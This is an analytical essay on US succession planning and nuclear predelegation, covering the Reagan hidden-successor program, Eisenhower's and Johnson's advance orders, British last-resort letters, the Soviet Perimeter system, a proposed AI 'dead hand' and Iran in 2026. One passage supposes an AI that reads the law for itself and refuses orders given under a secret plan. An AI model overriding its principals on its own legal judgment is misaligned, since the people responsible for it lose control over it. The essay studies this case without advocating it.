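A stopgap called Operation TREETOP was already in place. In *Emergency Procedures for Presidential Succession* (1980), national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Carter that Carter could disperse five potential successors with small support teams whenever he judged the strategic situation precarious. The memo enclosed a letter from John Macy, the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose staff had rehearsed the dispersal in May 1980 with stand-ins for the officials, in an exercise called Nine Lives. Macy's list of remaining problems included too little communications equipment and poor procedures for deciding when to disperse people and whom. He also listed the "legal interpretation associated with details of succession", which he had referred to the Justice Department. The government has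 withheld the eight-page summary of how the plan worked.

The Reagan administration ran Nine Lives again in March 1982, alongside a nuclear war exercise. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* includes a critique by a CIA official on the team that supported Richard Schweiker, the secretary of health and human services, as a hidden successor. Schweiker had served on the armed services committees of both houses, but had trouble following the briefing on the nuclear war plan. The official found it daunting that about 30 people were supposed to manage a world war and a country of 250 million. He also found it hard to believe that people in the command post were mainly discussing how to reconstitute Congress when bombers were three hours from their targets.

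That September Reagan signed NSDD-55, "Enduring National Leadership", which adopted the Nine Lives idea of dispersing and hiding presidential successors and created the National Program Office to carry it out. The directive was still highly classified when the National Security Archive described it.

The fullest official statement of principle came later, in PDD-67, a White House directive that Bill Clinton signed in October 1998 and that the government has declassified in part. Its overall goal was "enduring constitutional government", a cooperative effort among the president, Congress and the courts to preserve the constitutional framework in a catastrophe. The directive calls for "orderly succession" and allows emergency delegations of authority only where the law permits them. Each branch remains responsible for its own continuity. Nothing in the released pages lets anyone change the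 order of succession, though the annexes and some passages are missing.

### What reporters learned about the Reagan program

The claim that officials planned to depart from the law rests on journalism, mostly on interviews with people who took part. The journalist James Mann gives the most detailed account in *The Armageddon Plan* (2004). He reports that if nuclear war began or seemed about to begin, three teams would leave Washington for different places. Each had 40 to 60 officials, including a Cabinet member ready to become president and an experienced chief of staff. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then running a drug company, regularly served as chiefs of staff in the exercises. If the Soviet Union destroyed one team, the next would take over.

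Whichever Cabinet members were available took part, including Agriculture Secretary John Block and Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige. Mann suspects that some of these "presidents" would have been figureheads for a chief of staff who knew more about war, although the orders would have gone out in the Cabinet member's name.

According to Mann, the program set aside the legal rules of succession "in some circumstances" to save time. One planner told him that the planners had considered rebuilding Congress after an attack but decided that "it would be easier to operate without them." Replacing dead members would be slow, and a rebuilt House could elect a Speaker with a better claim to the presidency than a secretary of agriculture. This seems inconsistent with the CIA official's complaint that players in a 1982 exercise spent their time on restoring Congress. But that exercise took place six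 months before Reagan signed NSDD-55, and the planners may have changed their minds.

CNN had reported a different departure from the law in November 1991. AP's *Secret Agency Devises Plan for Post-Attack Government* (1991) summarizes the broadcast as saying that the National Program Office had a pool of elected and unelected people who could take over if all 17 lawful successors were incapacitated. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Had Secret Succession List, Network Says* identifies three of them as Howard Baker, a former Senate majority leader; Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the United Nations; and Richard Helms, a former CIA director. The White House would not comment.

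Helms had played the vice president in the 1982 war exercise, and someone could have mistaken a list of exercise players for a list of real successors. His name alone is therefore weak evidence, but CNN also described the pool's purpose.

The two accounts are often wrongly treated as one. Mann's hidden presidents were Cabinet members, who were in the statutory line of succession unless personally disqualified, and the complaint is that they might have taken office ahead of people above them in that line. CNN's were people outside the line who would have been called on only if no one in it was available.

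### September 2001 and the directives that followed

Mann writes that officials dropped the exercises in the early Clinton years, when a strike that wiped out the country's leaders seemed far-fetched. Continuity planning went on, as PDD-67 shows, and the government used the plans on 11 September 2001. Richard Clarke, then the White House counterterrorism chief, told ABC News for *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* (2004) that "the entire continuity-of-government program was activated" that morning. Every federal agency was ordered to open and staff an alternative headquarters outside Washington.

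Besides relaying the disputed shoot-down order, Cheney had the Speaker of the House, other congressional leaders and several Cabinet members taken to secure sites. Rumsfeld sent his deputy to a bunker. The succession part of the plans was not used because the president and vice president were both alive and in contact. The day therefore tested evacuation and communications but not the choice of a new commander.

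Some of the arrangements lasted for months. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Shadow government in hiding in case of attack* describes 75 or more officials living and working in mountainside bunkers. It also describes a separate rule that at least one Cabinet member must always be outside Washington. That rule fits the 1947 act well because it protects a lawful successor without changing anyone's place in the line of succession.

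George W. Bush replaced Clinton's policy in 2007 with NSPD-51. The White House's *National Continuity Policy* carries the heading "Unclassified with Top Secret/Codeword Annexes", so the public can read the principles but not the details. Barack Obama issued a successor directive, PPD-40, in 2016, and the government has not published its full text.

### Emergency orders that need only a signature

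Officials also prepare presidential emergency action documents, which are draft orders for a president to sign in a crisis. Vice's *Emergency Action Documents Show How the White House Plans for Apocalypse* quotes an official description of them as "pre-coordinated legal documents" for use when an emergency disrupts normal government. The anonymous blog post *Eisenhower Executive Order Continuity* (2022) reports that the government has never declassified one.

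The 1977 briefing for Mondale lists what many of these documents were for then. The portfolio for a general nuclear war held 20 documents, which the president and vice president kept with them at all times. Among the documents were a proclamation of war and orders to use troops to keep order, censor international communications and, if absolutely necessary, suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. Another would have called Congress into session and asked it to declare war, so planners in 1977 still expected Congress to have a role.

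The drafters claimed that existing statutes and the president's implied constitutional powers gave each document a legal basis. None took effect without "the signature of the President". This requirement makes the documents easier to reconcile with public law than advance nuclear authority, which a subordinate might use without a new order.

But requiring a signature works only if everyone knows who the president is. If a secretary of commerce in a bunker signed the order to use troops, its validity would depend on whether the secretary was really acting president. A machine that had never seen the text would also have trouble telling an approved draft from one somebody had written that morning. The drafts also go out of date. Agencies reviewed them in 1976 and changed most of them to keep up with new laws and reorganizations, but in August 1977 the revised versions were still waiting for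 approval, and officials had temporarily withdrawn one on censorship to revise it.

Even the standard procedures for processing signed emergency documents are secret. The Bush Library's *Continuity Emergency Documents* (2022) lists a report on them among the withheld papers, closed because it contains classified national security information. Those procedures might show how officials were meant to confirm that the right person had signed.

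### How a hidden successor would have proved a claim

Carter's directive comes closest to an answer. He told FEMA to keep developing ways of locating, contacting, "identifying, and authenticating dispersed successors" as a basis for determining who was legally president. This implies that officials would find out which successors were alive, contact them, and verify their identities before applying the statute. FEMA also ran a Central Locator System, which was meant to establish who was president or acting president and where that person was.

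The released papers don't show who would have carried out the last step, or what would have happened if two teams disagreed. Suppose the secretary of agriculture is with one team and the secretary of commerce with another, every successor ranked above them is dead, and the link between the two teams fails. Each team might believe the other has been destroyed. Under the 1947 act, the secretary of agriculture ranks higher and should take charge. But if the plan put the commerce secretary's team first, because it was better placed or had a stronger chief of staff, that team would start giving orders.

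Mann writes that participants discussed convincing outsiders that the new "president" was in charge by having the "president" order an American submarine to surface, since only someone in full control of the armed forces could do that. Mann points out that the US government uses a similar test, control of the military, when deciding whether to deal with a foreign leader after a coup.

The submarine test is circular as proof of legal authority. The captain is supposed to obey because the person giving the order is the lawful commander, but the planners would have cited the captain's obedience to show that the person was in command. The test has some value with a human crew, because a captain with doubts could refuse to surface. If an automated submarine surfaced whenever it received a valid code, its surfacing would prove only that somebody had the code.

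Proving a claim to the presidency also makes it harder to stay hidden. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council*, from 1980, compares ways of protecting a successor. A submarine would be hard to find, but connecting it to the warning networks would give away its position. A successor on a ship would have to send so much radio traffic to do the president's work that an enemy could track the ship. A successor on land would face the same risk if he or she had to convince thousands of machines, one command post after another, because each exchange would give the enemy another chance to find the sender.

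### Could the plans have been lawful?

Three situations need separating, because the law treats them very differently and the evidence for each comes from a different place.

| Who takes charge | Position under public law | Evidence that officials planned for it |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-ranking qualified survivor, kept alive by dispersal | Lawful under the 1947 act | Declassified papers |
| A lower-ranking Cabinet member, while someone higher is alive but out of contact | Doubtful | Mann's interviews |
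| An outsider, after every lawful successor is dead or disabled | No known statute allows it | CNN's 1991 report |

Defenders of the plans argue first that secrecy helps successors survive. The 1980 National Security Council paper notes that the locations of the main federal relocation sites were public, and assumes that the Soviet Union would aim as many weapons at them as it needed to destroy them. It concludes that a successor's chances of survival depend partly on how uncertain the enemy is about the successor's location. Planners therefore considered moving successors at random among ordinary buildings such as motels and schools. One analysis used as many as 650 prepared sites, and the list would have been useless if published.

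Defenders of the plans can also argue that they serve the statute. A line of succession is of little use if one bomb can kill everyone in it, and both Carter's and Clinton's directives tie the planning to lawful succession. Even the outsiders in CNN's report would have displaced nobody, since they would have taken over only when no one in the statutory line was left. The country would then have either a civilian leader without legal authority or no civilian leader at all, and many people would prefer that civilian to a general.

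The argument for letting a junior Cabinet member take command first is that a nuclear war might leave only minutes to find the next living person on the list, as the Reagan planners feared. The 1947 act passes over a Cabinet member who is under a disability, and a lawyer could argue that a successor nobody can reach is unable to serve. Herbert Brownell made a similar argument to Congress in 1965 about a president out of contact abroad. On this reading, a secretary of agriculture who takes command when nobody can reach the secretary of state isn't breaking the law.

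Critics reply that a president can't settle this by secret order, because the Constitution leaves the line below the vice president to Congress. Mann told ABC News that the Reagan plan was "never authorized by the Constitution or any federal law". *Continuity of Government*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that ordinary emergency planning isn't enough because departments can delegate their work but nobody can delegate the presidency, so an established line of succession is the only solution.

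The critics' best evidence is the planners' reported reason for leaving Congress out. Under the 1947 act, a Cabinet member acting as president has to give way to a new Speaker. If the planners avoided rebuilding the House partly for that reason, they understood that the law might favor someone other than the Cabinet member. A plan designed to keep a new Speaker from being chosen doesn't serve the act, even if each step in it has a defensible explanation.

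The outsiders have the weakest legal case. Article II lets Congress choose an "Officer" to act as president, so Congress could probably have passed a law adding the ambassador to the United Nations to the list. A retired CIA director holds no office and would have to be appointed to one first. Reagan could have asked Congress for such a law without revealing any bunkers, but Mann reports that the administration chose not to.

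An obscure successor could still be lawful, though. Brookings' *President Michael Armacost* describes a hypothetical attack on an inauguration, when the old Cabinet has left and the Senate hasn't yet confirmed the new one. In January 1989, Michael Armacost, a career diplomat few Americans had heard of, was acting secretary of state. By the article's count, he was fourth in line to the presidency for five days, until the Senate confirmed James Baker. Whether an acting secretary can succeed to the presidency is disputed, but if so, the public law could have made Armacost commander in chief without any secret plan.

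### What the conflict would do to a machine

Suppose an attack at noon kills the president, the vice president, the president pro tempore and the five most senior Cabinet members. The Speaker survives but is stuck in a car outside Washington with no working phone. The secretary of agriculture is at a hidden site with a team and a secure link. At 12:20 the secretary orders a fleet of automated aircraft to move to new bases. At 1:00 the Speaker reaches a phone, resigns from the House, takes the oath and orders the fleet to stay where it is.

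| What engineers have loaded | At 12:20 | At 1:00 |
|---|---|---|
| The public law, with the Speaker listed as alive | Rejects the secretary's order | Obeys the Speaker |
| A secret plan that gives command to the first team in contact | Obeys the secretary | Still obeys the secretary, unless the plan tells it to switch |

Between 12:20 and 1:00, the aircraft following the public law have no commander whose orders they will accept. If a second wave of missiles is on the way, they may not survive until the Speaker reaches a phone, which is the failure the Reagan planners feared. The aircraft following the secret plan move in time, but from 1:00 they are taking orders from someone the 1947 act requires to step aside.

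A fleet in which some aircraft followed the public law and others the secret plan would be worse than a fleet that followed either one alone. Only contractors with the right clearances could load the secret plan, so even without a programming error, whether an aircraft obeyed the Speaker or the secretary might depend on which company had built it.

Certified determinations would help if the signers were alive and had agreed beforehand on what to certify. The officials on the secretary's team could sign a statement that the Speaker was out of contact and the secretary was acting president. The machine would then need a list of the people allowed to sign. If that list was secret and the machine didn't have it, the machine would reject a genuine certificate.

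An AI that reads the law for itself might well have read Mann's article if it was trained on public documents. If an unfamiliar Cabinet member gave orders from a bunker while the Speaker was still alive, the AI could reasonably treat that as a sign of a coup. If it had clearance to read the plan, it would have to decide whether a presidential directive can override a statute. The ordinary legal answer is no, and an AI that followed it would refuse the order the plan was written to deliver. Its designers would have to decide beforehand whether they wanted it to refuse.

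Secrecy also limits who can find mistakes. The FAS page states that the heads of departments created after 1947 are not in the line of succession. Congress has in fact added them, but the error does little harm because anyone can compare the page with the statute. A similar error in a classified plan might go unnoticed until someone used the plan. Investigators may also be unable to find the records later. The FBI released 906 pages on the National Program Office to The Black Vault (2015), a website that collects government records, and said that any further records had been destroyed in 2009.

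### Publishing the rule and hiding the places

The case for secrecy is much stronger for locations than for the rule that picks the successor. An enemy who knew where the secretary of agriculture was could kill the secretary, but the secretary's place in the line of succession, ahead of the secretary of commerce, is already printed in the US Code. The government could therefore publish the rule for choosing a commander after an attack and keep the sites, routes and radio frequencies secret. Departments already do something close to this. According to FAS, most have published their own lines of succession in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and only a few have classified them.

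Publication could even serve the plans' purpose. Clinton's directive calls continuity planning a critical part of deterrence, and the presidency's ability to survive a first strike can deter only an enemy who has heard of it.

Some parts of the rule might still need to stay secret. If the published text gave command to the next successor after 20 minutes without contact, an enemy could bypass the Speaker by jamming the Speaker's phone for 21 minutes. Congress could state in law that a successor whom nobody can reach is passed over until contact resumes, and keep the number of minutes in a classified annex. The law would also settle whether being out of contact counts as a disability, which the Reagan planners apparently had to decide for themselves.

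Review by congressional leaders is a more modest remedy, and it has a partial precedent. Brzezinski told Carter in 1980 that Macy had briefed the top five officials in line below the vice president. By statute, those five would have included the Speaker and the president pro tempore, but they were briefed, which is not the same as approving the plan. These two leaders also have a personal stake, since a plan that skips over unreachable successors could skip over them. It would help to add the minority leaders and the heads of the judiciary committees to the review, and to have a government lawyer write an opinion on the plan that stays on file in Congress.

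A few people with clearances can't replace thousands of outside readers, but they can thoroughly test whether the secret plan and the published law ever name different successors. There are 18 people in line, counting the vice president. If each can be available, out of contact or dead, there are 3^18 combinations, or about 387 million. A computer could run every combination through both the law and the plan and list the cases where the results differ. Reviewers could then tell the public how many conflicts they found, and what kind, without revealing any locations.

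Such a test would miss disputed cases, such as an acting secretary or a half-conscious vice president, because they don't fit into three categories. It would also require an agreed reading of the statute to compare the plan with. But it would detect a plan that put the secretary of commerce ahead of the secretary of agriculture, and it would show whether the outsiders CNN reported would step in only when none of the 18 people on the list is available. If Congress wants someone in charge at that point, it could extend the list by law to officers who live and work far from Washington.

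## What happens when orders are written in advance for a leader's death?

A longer line of succession helps only if the armed forces can reach somebody on it in time. Since the 1950s, nuclear-armed governments have also planned for when the forces can't. Leaders wrote the order beforehand and left it with people who would probably still be at their posts. This is advance delegation, which gives subordinates authority to use if stated conditions occur.

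An order of this kind is close to a program because it pairs a condition with an instruction. An engineer treating it as a specification would want to know what triggers it, who or what decides that the trigger has occurred, who then holds authority, and when that authority ends.

### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

On 18 April 1956, President Dwight Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons against air attack, and on 22 May 1957 he approved a broader authorization, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. Officials then drafted detailed instructions, which Eisenhower kept revising until 1960.

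The central wording appears in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, an order from the Joint Chiefs to the head of the nuclear bomber force. Certain commanders could use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances" clearly ruled out a specific decision by the president or any "other person empowered to act in his stead". In the notation of the earlier examples, the rule looks roughly like this:

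```
a named commander may use nuclear weapons at time t
    if a listed attack is under way at t
    and there is clearly no time for a decision by the president
        or another person empowered to act for the president
    and not [the commander can communicate with either of them at t]
```

The list of attacks is fairly concrete. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), it included a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an air attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied, and a nuclear attack on the country itself. Sensors could detect most of these, but someone would have to decide what made an assault "major". The instructions mostly did not distinguish conventional from nuclear attacks on forces overseas, so if Soviet-bloc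 tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have answered with nuclear weapons.

The second condition requires the commander to forecast whether the attack will do its damage before a decision could come from Washington. A February 1957 draft, The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), left this to "the judgment of the operational commander". The later instructions used the stricter word "clearly", but the same commander still had to make the judgment.

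Eisenhower worried about careless use and tightened the language himself. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and he later asked the deputy defense secretary to meet them and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit". The Joint Chiefs also made each commander responsible for ensuring that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". These safeguards depended on a few officers whom the president trusted and whom his deputies could brief in person, whereas software would have only the wording of the instructions.

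The rule applies the same way whether the president is dead or healthy with a broken telephone, so the commander never has to decide what "inability" means. But the phrase about another person "empowered to act" makes succession law relevant again. Suppose a president today were unconscious after an attack, and the vice president answered the commander's call within five minutes. The vice president would have no power to decide unless the vice president and eight department heads had already signed a Section 4 declaration. Without that declaration, under wording like Eisenhower's, the commander could lawfully order a nuclear strike that the vice president could not. A human commander would almost certainly defer to the vice president anyway, but a program would do so only if an engineer had thought of the case.

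### "Furtherance" and the president who cannot be found

John Kennedy kept Eisenhower's instructions in force. Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version, code-named Furtherance, on 26 March 1964. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described it that September in a memo now published by the National Security Archive as *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

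Bundy divided the permitted uses into four situations. In two, commanders could defend against an air or space attack, or act against an imminent missile attack from the sea, without calling the president if the delay would let the attack through. They could hit only military targets in the air or at sea. In the other two, commanders had to make every effort to reach the president first. They could answer a nuclear attack on the United States with a strategic attack on the Soviet Union, and a major assault on American forces with strikes on the attackers, but not on the Soviet Union. Bundy traced the distinction to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was much less serious when the weapons would hit only military forces. The same principle would suit automated forces, which could have more freedom to intercept a missile than to attack a city.

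The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) gives three conditions for retaliation after an attack on the United States: a surprise attack, a president and successors whom nobody could reach, and a confirmed nuclear detonation on American territory. The response was far less specific than these conditions. It covered the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc, which the director of the Joint Staff interpreted in March 1964 as every communist ally of Moscow or Beijing, with only Yugoslavia exempt.

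The documents are less consistent about who would have been in charge. On 4 March 1964 a military aide, General Chester Clifton, took notes while the Joint Chiefs briefed Johnson. According to his notes, the vice president would decide if commanders could not reach the president, and if there was no vice president, "then the power is in McNamara's hands", meaning Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. The vice presidency was vacant at the time. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) points out that the next person in line by law was the Speaker of the House.

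Three months earlier, Johnson had signed the letter allowing Speaker John McCormack to take over if Johnson could not communicate. On Clifton's account, then, Johnson's two plans for his own absence named different people. If Johnson had died that evening, holder(t) would have returned McCormack, while the generals would have looked to McNamara. The notes are an aide's handwritten summary and much of the order is still classified, so they are better evidence of how people in the room understood the rule than of its exact terms.

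By October 1968 Johnson's advisers thought the rule was unsafe. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record Defense Secretary Clark Clifford explaining that Furtherance existed for a president who "has been killed or cannot be found", and that its purpose was to keep the chain of command from breaking down. He proposed three changes:

1. Commanders could respond against the Soviet Union or China, instead of having to strike both, and could limit the response if the attack was small or accidental.
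2. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.
3. They would receive two documents instead of one. The second was a summary of nuclear agreements with other countries.

"This was dangerous," Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor as national security adviser, said of the old version. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

If a single Soviet warhead fired by mistake had destroyed Washington and cut off everyone in the line of succession, all three conditions for retaliation would have been met. The orders would then have called for a full attack on both the Soviet Union and China, even though China had done nothing. The general war plan had allowed a president to spare China since the early 1960s, but the orders for use after a president's death didn't include that option until 1968. Engineers would recognize the problem of two documents that should agree but that different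 people update at different times.

It is also unclear whether the old rule permitted a full response or required one. The National Security Archive describes commanders who "could respond" with an all-out attack, while Clifford told Johnson that the earlier instructions had "ordered" a full response. An officer might have some latitude to interpret the rule, but programmers would have to specify whether "authorized" means "may" or "must".

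The delegation needed its own line of succession, so the 1968 papers set out how "personal authority" under Furtherance would pass to someone else if one of the main commanders was unavailable. According to Burr, there is no public record of whether any such delegation survives today.

### Britain's sealed letters

Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the captains of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. According to Forces News, the letters are handwritten and identical, and are kept in a safe inside another safe for use if a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain and killed everyone in authority. Each reportedly contains one of four instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgment, or place the submarine under American or Australian command if possible.

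That list comes from historians and former officials, and the government has never confirmed it. In July 2026, as Andy Burnham was replacing Keir Starmer as prime minister, the Ministry of Defence said in response to a freedom of information request that it held no information on the options (Pashby, in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*).

The captain has to decide whether Britain has been destroyed. One reported test is whether BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme is still on the air, which Pollock, in *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack*, takes from a 2002 article in the *London Review of Books*. A cheap receiver could run the same check, but a power cut could silence the programme, and an enemy could broadcast a recording of it. A captain would presumably weigh the silence against everything else the crew could hear.

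Who holds authority after the prime minister's death depends on the order in the envelope. If the order is to retaliate, the prime minister has already made the decision. If it is "use your own judgment", the captain decides, and if it gives command to a foreign government, that government decides. Engineers could not test a machine's response to the order beforehand, because the contents of the envelope are secret even from the ministry that runs the submarines.

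A submarine can't collect a new letter while on patrol, so after a change of prime minister it presumably carries the predecessor's letter until it returns. For those weeks, its last-resort instructions would come from someone who no longer holds the office.

British prime ministers have also chosen nuclear deputies, who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons if the prime minister were dead or out of reach while the government still functioned. The historian Peter Hennessy found in declassified papers that Harold Macmillan picked two of his ministers, R. A. Butler and Selwyn Lloyd, in the early 1960s. Naming a deputy is closer to real succession than leaving the decision to whoever is on duty. But the prime minister chooses the deputies privately, because Britain has no statutory line of succession like the American one. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care with Covid-19 in April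 2020, the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, stood in for him, and ministers declined to explain who would take nuclear decisions. A command system could use a secret name as easily as a public one, but outsiders could not check that the name was correct.

### The Soviet "dead hand"

Soviet leaders also feared an attack that would kill them before they could respond. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied both countries' command systems, wrote that giving generals launch authority in advance was "anathema" in the Soviet political culture of centralized control (Blair, 2014). He wrote that the Soviet Union therefore dug deep bunkers and built a system that automated retaliation. The system, officially named Perimeter, went on duty in 1985.

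The best-informed source is Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system and later described it to Western researchers. *Dead Hand System*, a page on the radio hobbyist wiki HFUnderground, reproduces an account that appears to rest on his and gives most of the sequence. Other descriptions fill in the beginning and end.

1. In a crisis, someone in the leadership switches the system on.
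2. Sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, such as ground tremors, light and a jump in air pressure.
3. If they find them, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff's war room still work.
4. If the links work and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system assumes that officials are alive to give orders, and shuts down.
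5. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
6. Command rockets take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they fly.

Accounts differ on whether a person acts between the fifth step and the sixth. In a 1993 *New York Times* story, quoted in The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*, the sensors and the broken link lead to signals that reach the rockets, with no person in between. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In Hoffman's account, duty officers had to confirm that leaders had activated the system, that contact with them was lost and that nuclear explosions had occurred before launching the command rockets. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism,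 Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts three officers in the bunker.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "automated". RAND, an American research organization, uses it for a system that can launch without oversight or live commands "from national leadership", a description that fits with or without officers in the bunker. Yarynich's direct experience makes it more likely that the system had officers, but few details are public, and a later Russian version could differ.

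The officers' role would have been narrow in any case. Deep underground, they would have had the same sensor readings and dead telephone line as the machine. Their ability to refuse to launch matters a great deal, but they would have had little independent evidence for refusing.

Requiring two signals protects against false alarms only if the signals fail independently. Suppose the sensors give a false reading in one hour out of 10,000 and the link fails equally often. If the failures are independent, they coincide in one hour out of 100 million. But a large conventional explosion could set off the sensors and cut the cables. If the cause of a false reading also breaks the link one time in ten, the combined error occurs in one hour out of 100,000, a thousand times as often. RAND treats a false indication of attack from this system as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

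| Plan | Trigger | Who judges | Who then holds authority | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions | A listed attack, with clearly no time for a decision from above | The commander | The commander, for nuclear use only | When the commander can reach the president or someone empowered to act for the president |
| Furtherance, for retaliation | A confirmed nuclear explosion on US soil, with the president and successors out of reach | The commander | The commander or a designated stand-in | Not public; Johnson understood the rules to be basically Eisenhower's |
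| Letters of last resort | Britain apparently destroyed and its leaders dead | The submarine's captain | The dead prime minister's choice, the captain or an ally, depending on the letter | Not public |
| Perimeter | Activation in a crisis, signs of a nuclear explosion and dead links to the General Staff | Sensors and a program, then probably duty officers | Whoever is in the bunker | No known end point after authority passes |

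### The proposal for an American version

In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving a president less time to learn of an attack, choose a response and get the order out. They suggested an AI-based system, with responses decided beforehand, that would detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the nuclear forces.

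This goes further than Perimeter as Yarynich and Hoffman describe it, because no duty officer would take the last step. A president's decision could also take effect long after it was made. If a president approved a set of responses in January and died in an attack in June, the system would carry out the January decision. Before a successor could cancel it, the system would have to verify that he or she was the successor.

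Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the following month that he disagreed with the article. He strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command. Luke O'Brien, an Army officer, replied in the same magazine that the United States should not pursue a dead hand.

One strong objection is that the United States has never suffered a nuclear attack, so such a system would have to be trained on simulations written by people who might all have missed the same thing. Another is that missile submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so retaliation doesn't have to begin within minutes. But the submarine crews would still need a valid order, and a strike on Washington might leave nobody with the authority to send one. A president can deal with that without an AI by delegating authority to a human commander in advance, as Eisenhower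 did in his instructions.

By late 2026 the proposal had gained no visible official support, and it runs counter to the promises of human control over nuclear use made since 2022. The United States did once have a rocket that, while in flight, could broadcast launch orders to its missiles. The War Zone describes it as very similar to Perimeter's, but it only delivered orders that people had already decided to give. Officials now mostly debate the use of AI in early warning and in advising leaders.

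### Iran after 28 February 2026

Iran's plans, unlike those of the Cold War, faced the event they were written for. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American and Israeli strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and Mohammad Pakpour, the head of the Revolutionary Guards. The Guards control Iran's ballistic missiles and answered only to Khamenei.

The next day Al Jazeera pressed Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi about attacks on Gulf states, including Oman, which had mediated Iran's nuclear talks. "What happened in Oman was not our choice," he said, adding that military units were "in fact independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance (Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026)).

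Reporting supports the claim that the Guards had prepared for this. Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say* (2026), which draws on six Iranian and regional sources, reports that the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack. A deputy defense minister said on television that each figure in the command structure had named successors three ranks down. The doctrine dates back almost twenty years, to Iran's study of how Iraq's forces collapsed in 2003. RFE/RL adds that each of the 31 provinces has its own Guards headquarters and chain of command.

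The Guards therefore had a plan for who would take over, and it seems to have worked. Ahmad Vahidi has led them in practice since the day Pakpour died, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026), although a round of appointments formalized most of the military structure only in August.

Stopping the strikes was harder. A three-member interim council had taken over Khamenei's role, and on 7 March one of its members, President Masoud Pezeshkian, apologized to neighboring countries and said that Iran's forces should no longer attack them unless attacks came from their territory. He suggested that the earlier strikes were made under "fire at will" instructions after senior commanders were killed (Azmi (2026), in *Why did Iran's president apologise?*, BBC). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates intercepted more missiles that afternoon. Another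 council member, the judiciary chief Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, wrote that "intense attacks on these targets will continue" (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy (2026), in *Iran sends conflicting signals on war*).

Azmi thought continued strikes could mean either that orders were failing to get through or that hardliners were refusing to scale back. Public reporting hasn't established which was right. The day after Pezeshkian's speech, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, announced that it had picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba.

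These reports show that Iranian officials described such instructions and that the Guards had decentralized beforehand. They don't include the text of any instruction or show that a unit cut off from its superiors chose a particular target. Araghchi and Pezeshkian had an obvious reason to say that nobody in Tehran had ordered attacks on countries they wanted to calm. *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group hostile to the Iranian government, argues that strikes on several Gulf states within hours of each other point to a planned regional operation, and that the talk of lost control was rhetoric.

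Both accounts could be partly true, since units can follow a central plan written months earlier without anyone commanding them on the day. As far as the reports show, people, not software, were applying the instructions. An automated missile battery with the same orders and no working link would have been even less likely to receive news of the apology.

### What giving authority to a post leaves unsolved

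Most of these plans don't depend on identifying the lawful successor. They give a limited power to whoever commands a bomber force, a submarine or a bunker, which can work for the first minutes or hours even if no one knows who is president. Such plans are fairly easy to program, because a list of posts is simpler than the 25th Amendment, and a detonation or a dead communications line is easier to detect than a president's "inability".

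But a commander still has to know who the president's successors are, both when the delegated authority begins and when it ends. Furtherance allowed retaliation for an attack on the United States only when the successors were out of reach too, and a commander can't conclude that without knowing who they are. Eisenhower's authority ended once the commander could communicate with the president or a person empowered to act for the president. Suppose the link comes back after three hours and the secretary of agriculture is on the line, claiming to be acting president. Before giving up the authority, the commander has to work out whether everyone higher on the list is dead or disabled. A machine in the same position would need to compute something like holder(t) from a log that is three hours out of date.

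Advance orders also delegate only a small part of the president's power. A bomber commander authorized to retaliate has no authority to accept a ceasefire, reassure an ally or convene Congress. Someone must still become president, and the more the commander does before then, the fewer choices the new president will have.

Advance orders temporarily replace the problem of succession with a simpler one, but someone must still take command afterward. They are most useful when the delegated action is limited and easy to reverse. For example, an order that sends surveillance drones home after six hours without contact doesn't require a successor, and if it takes effect by mistake, only one patrol is missed.

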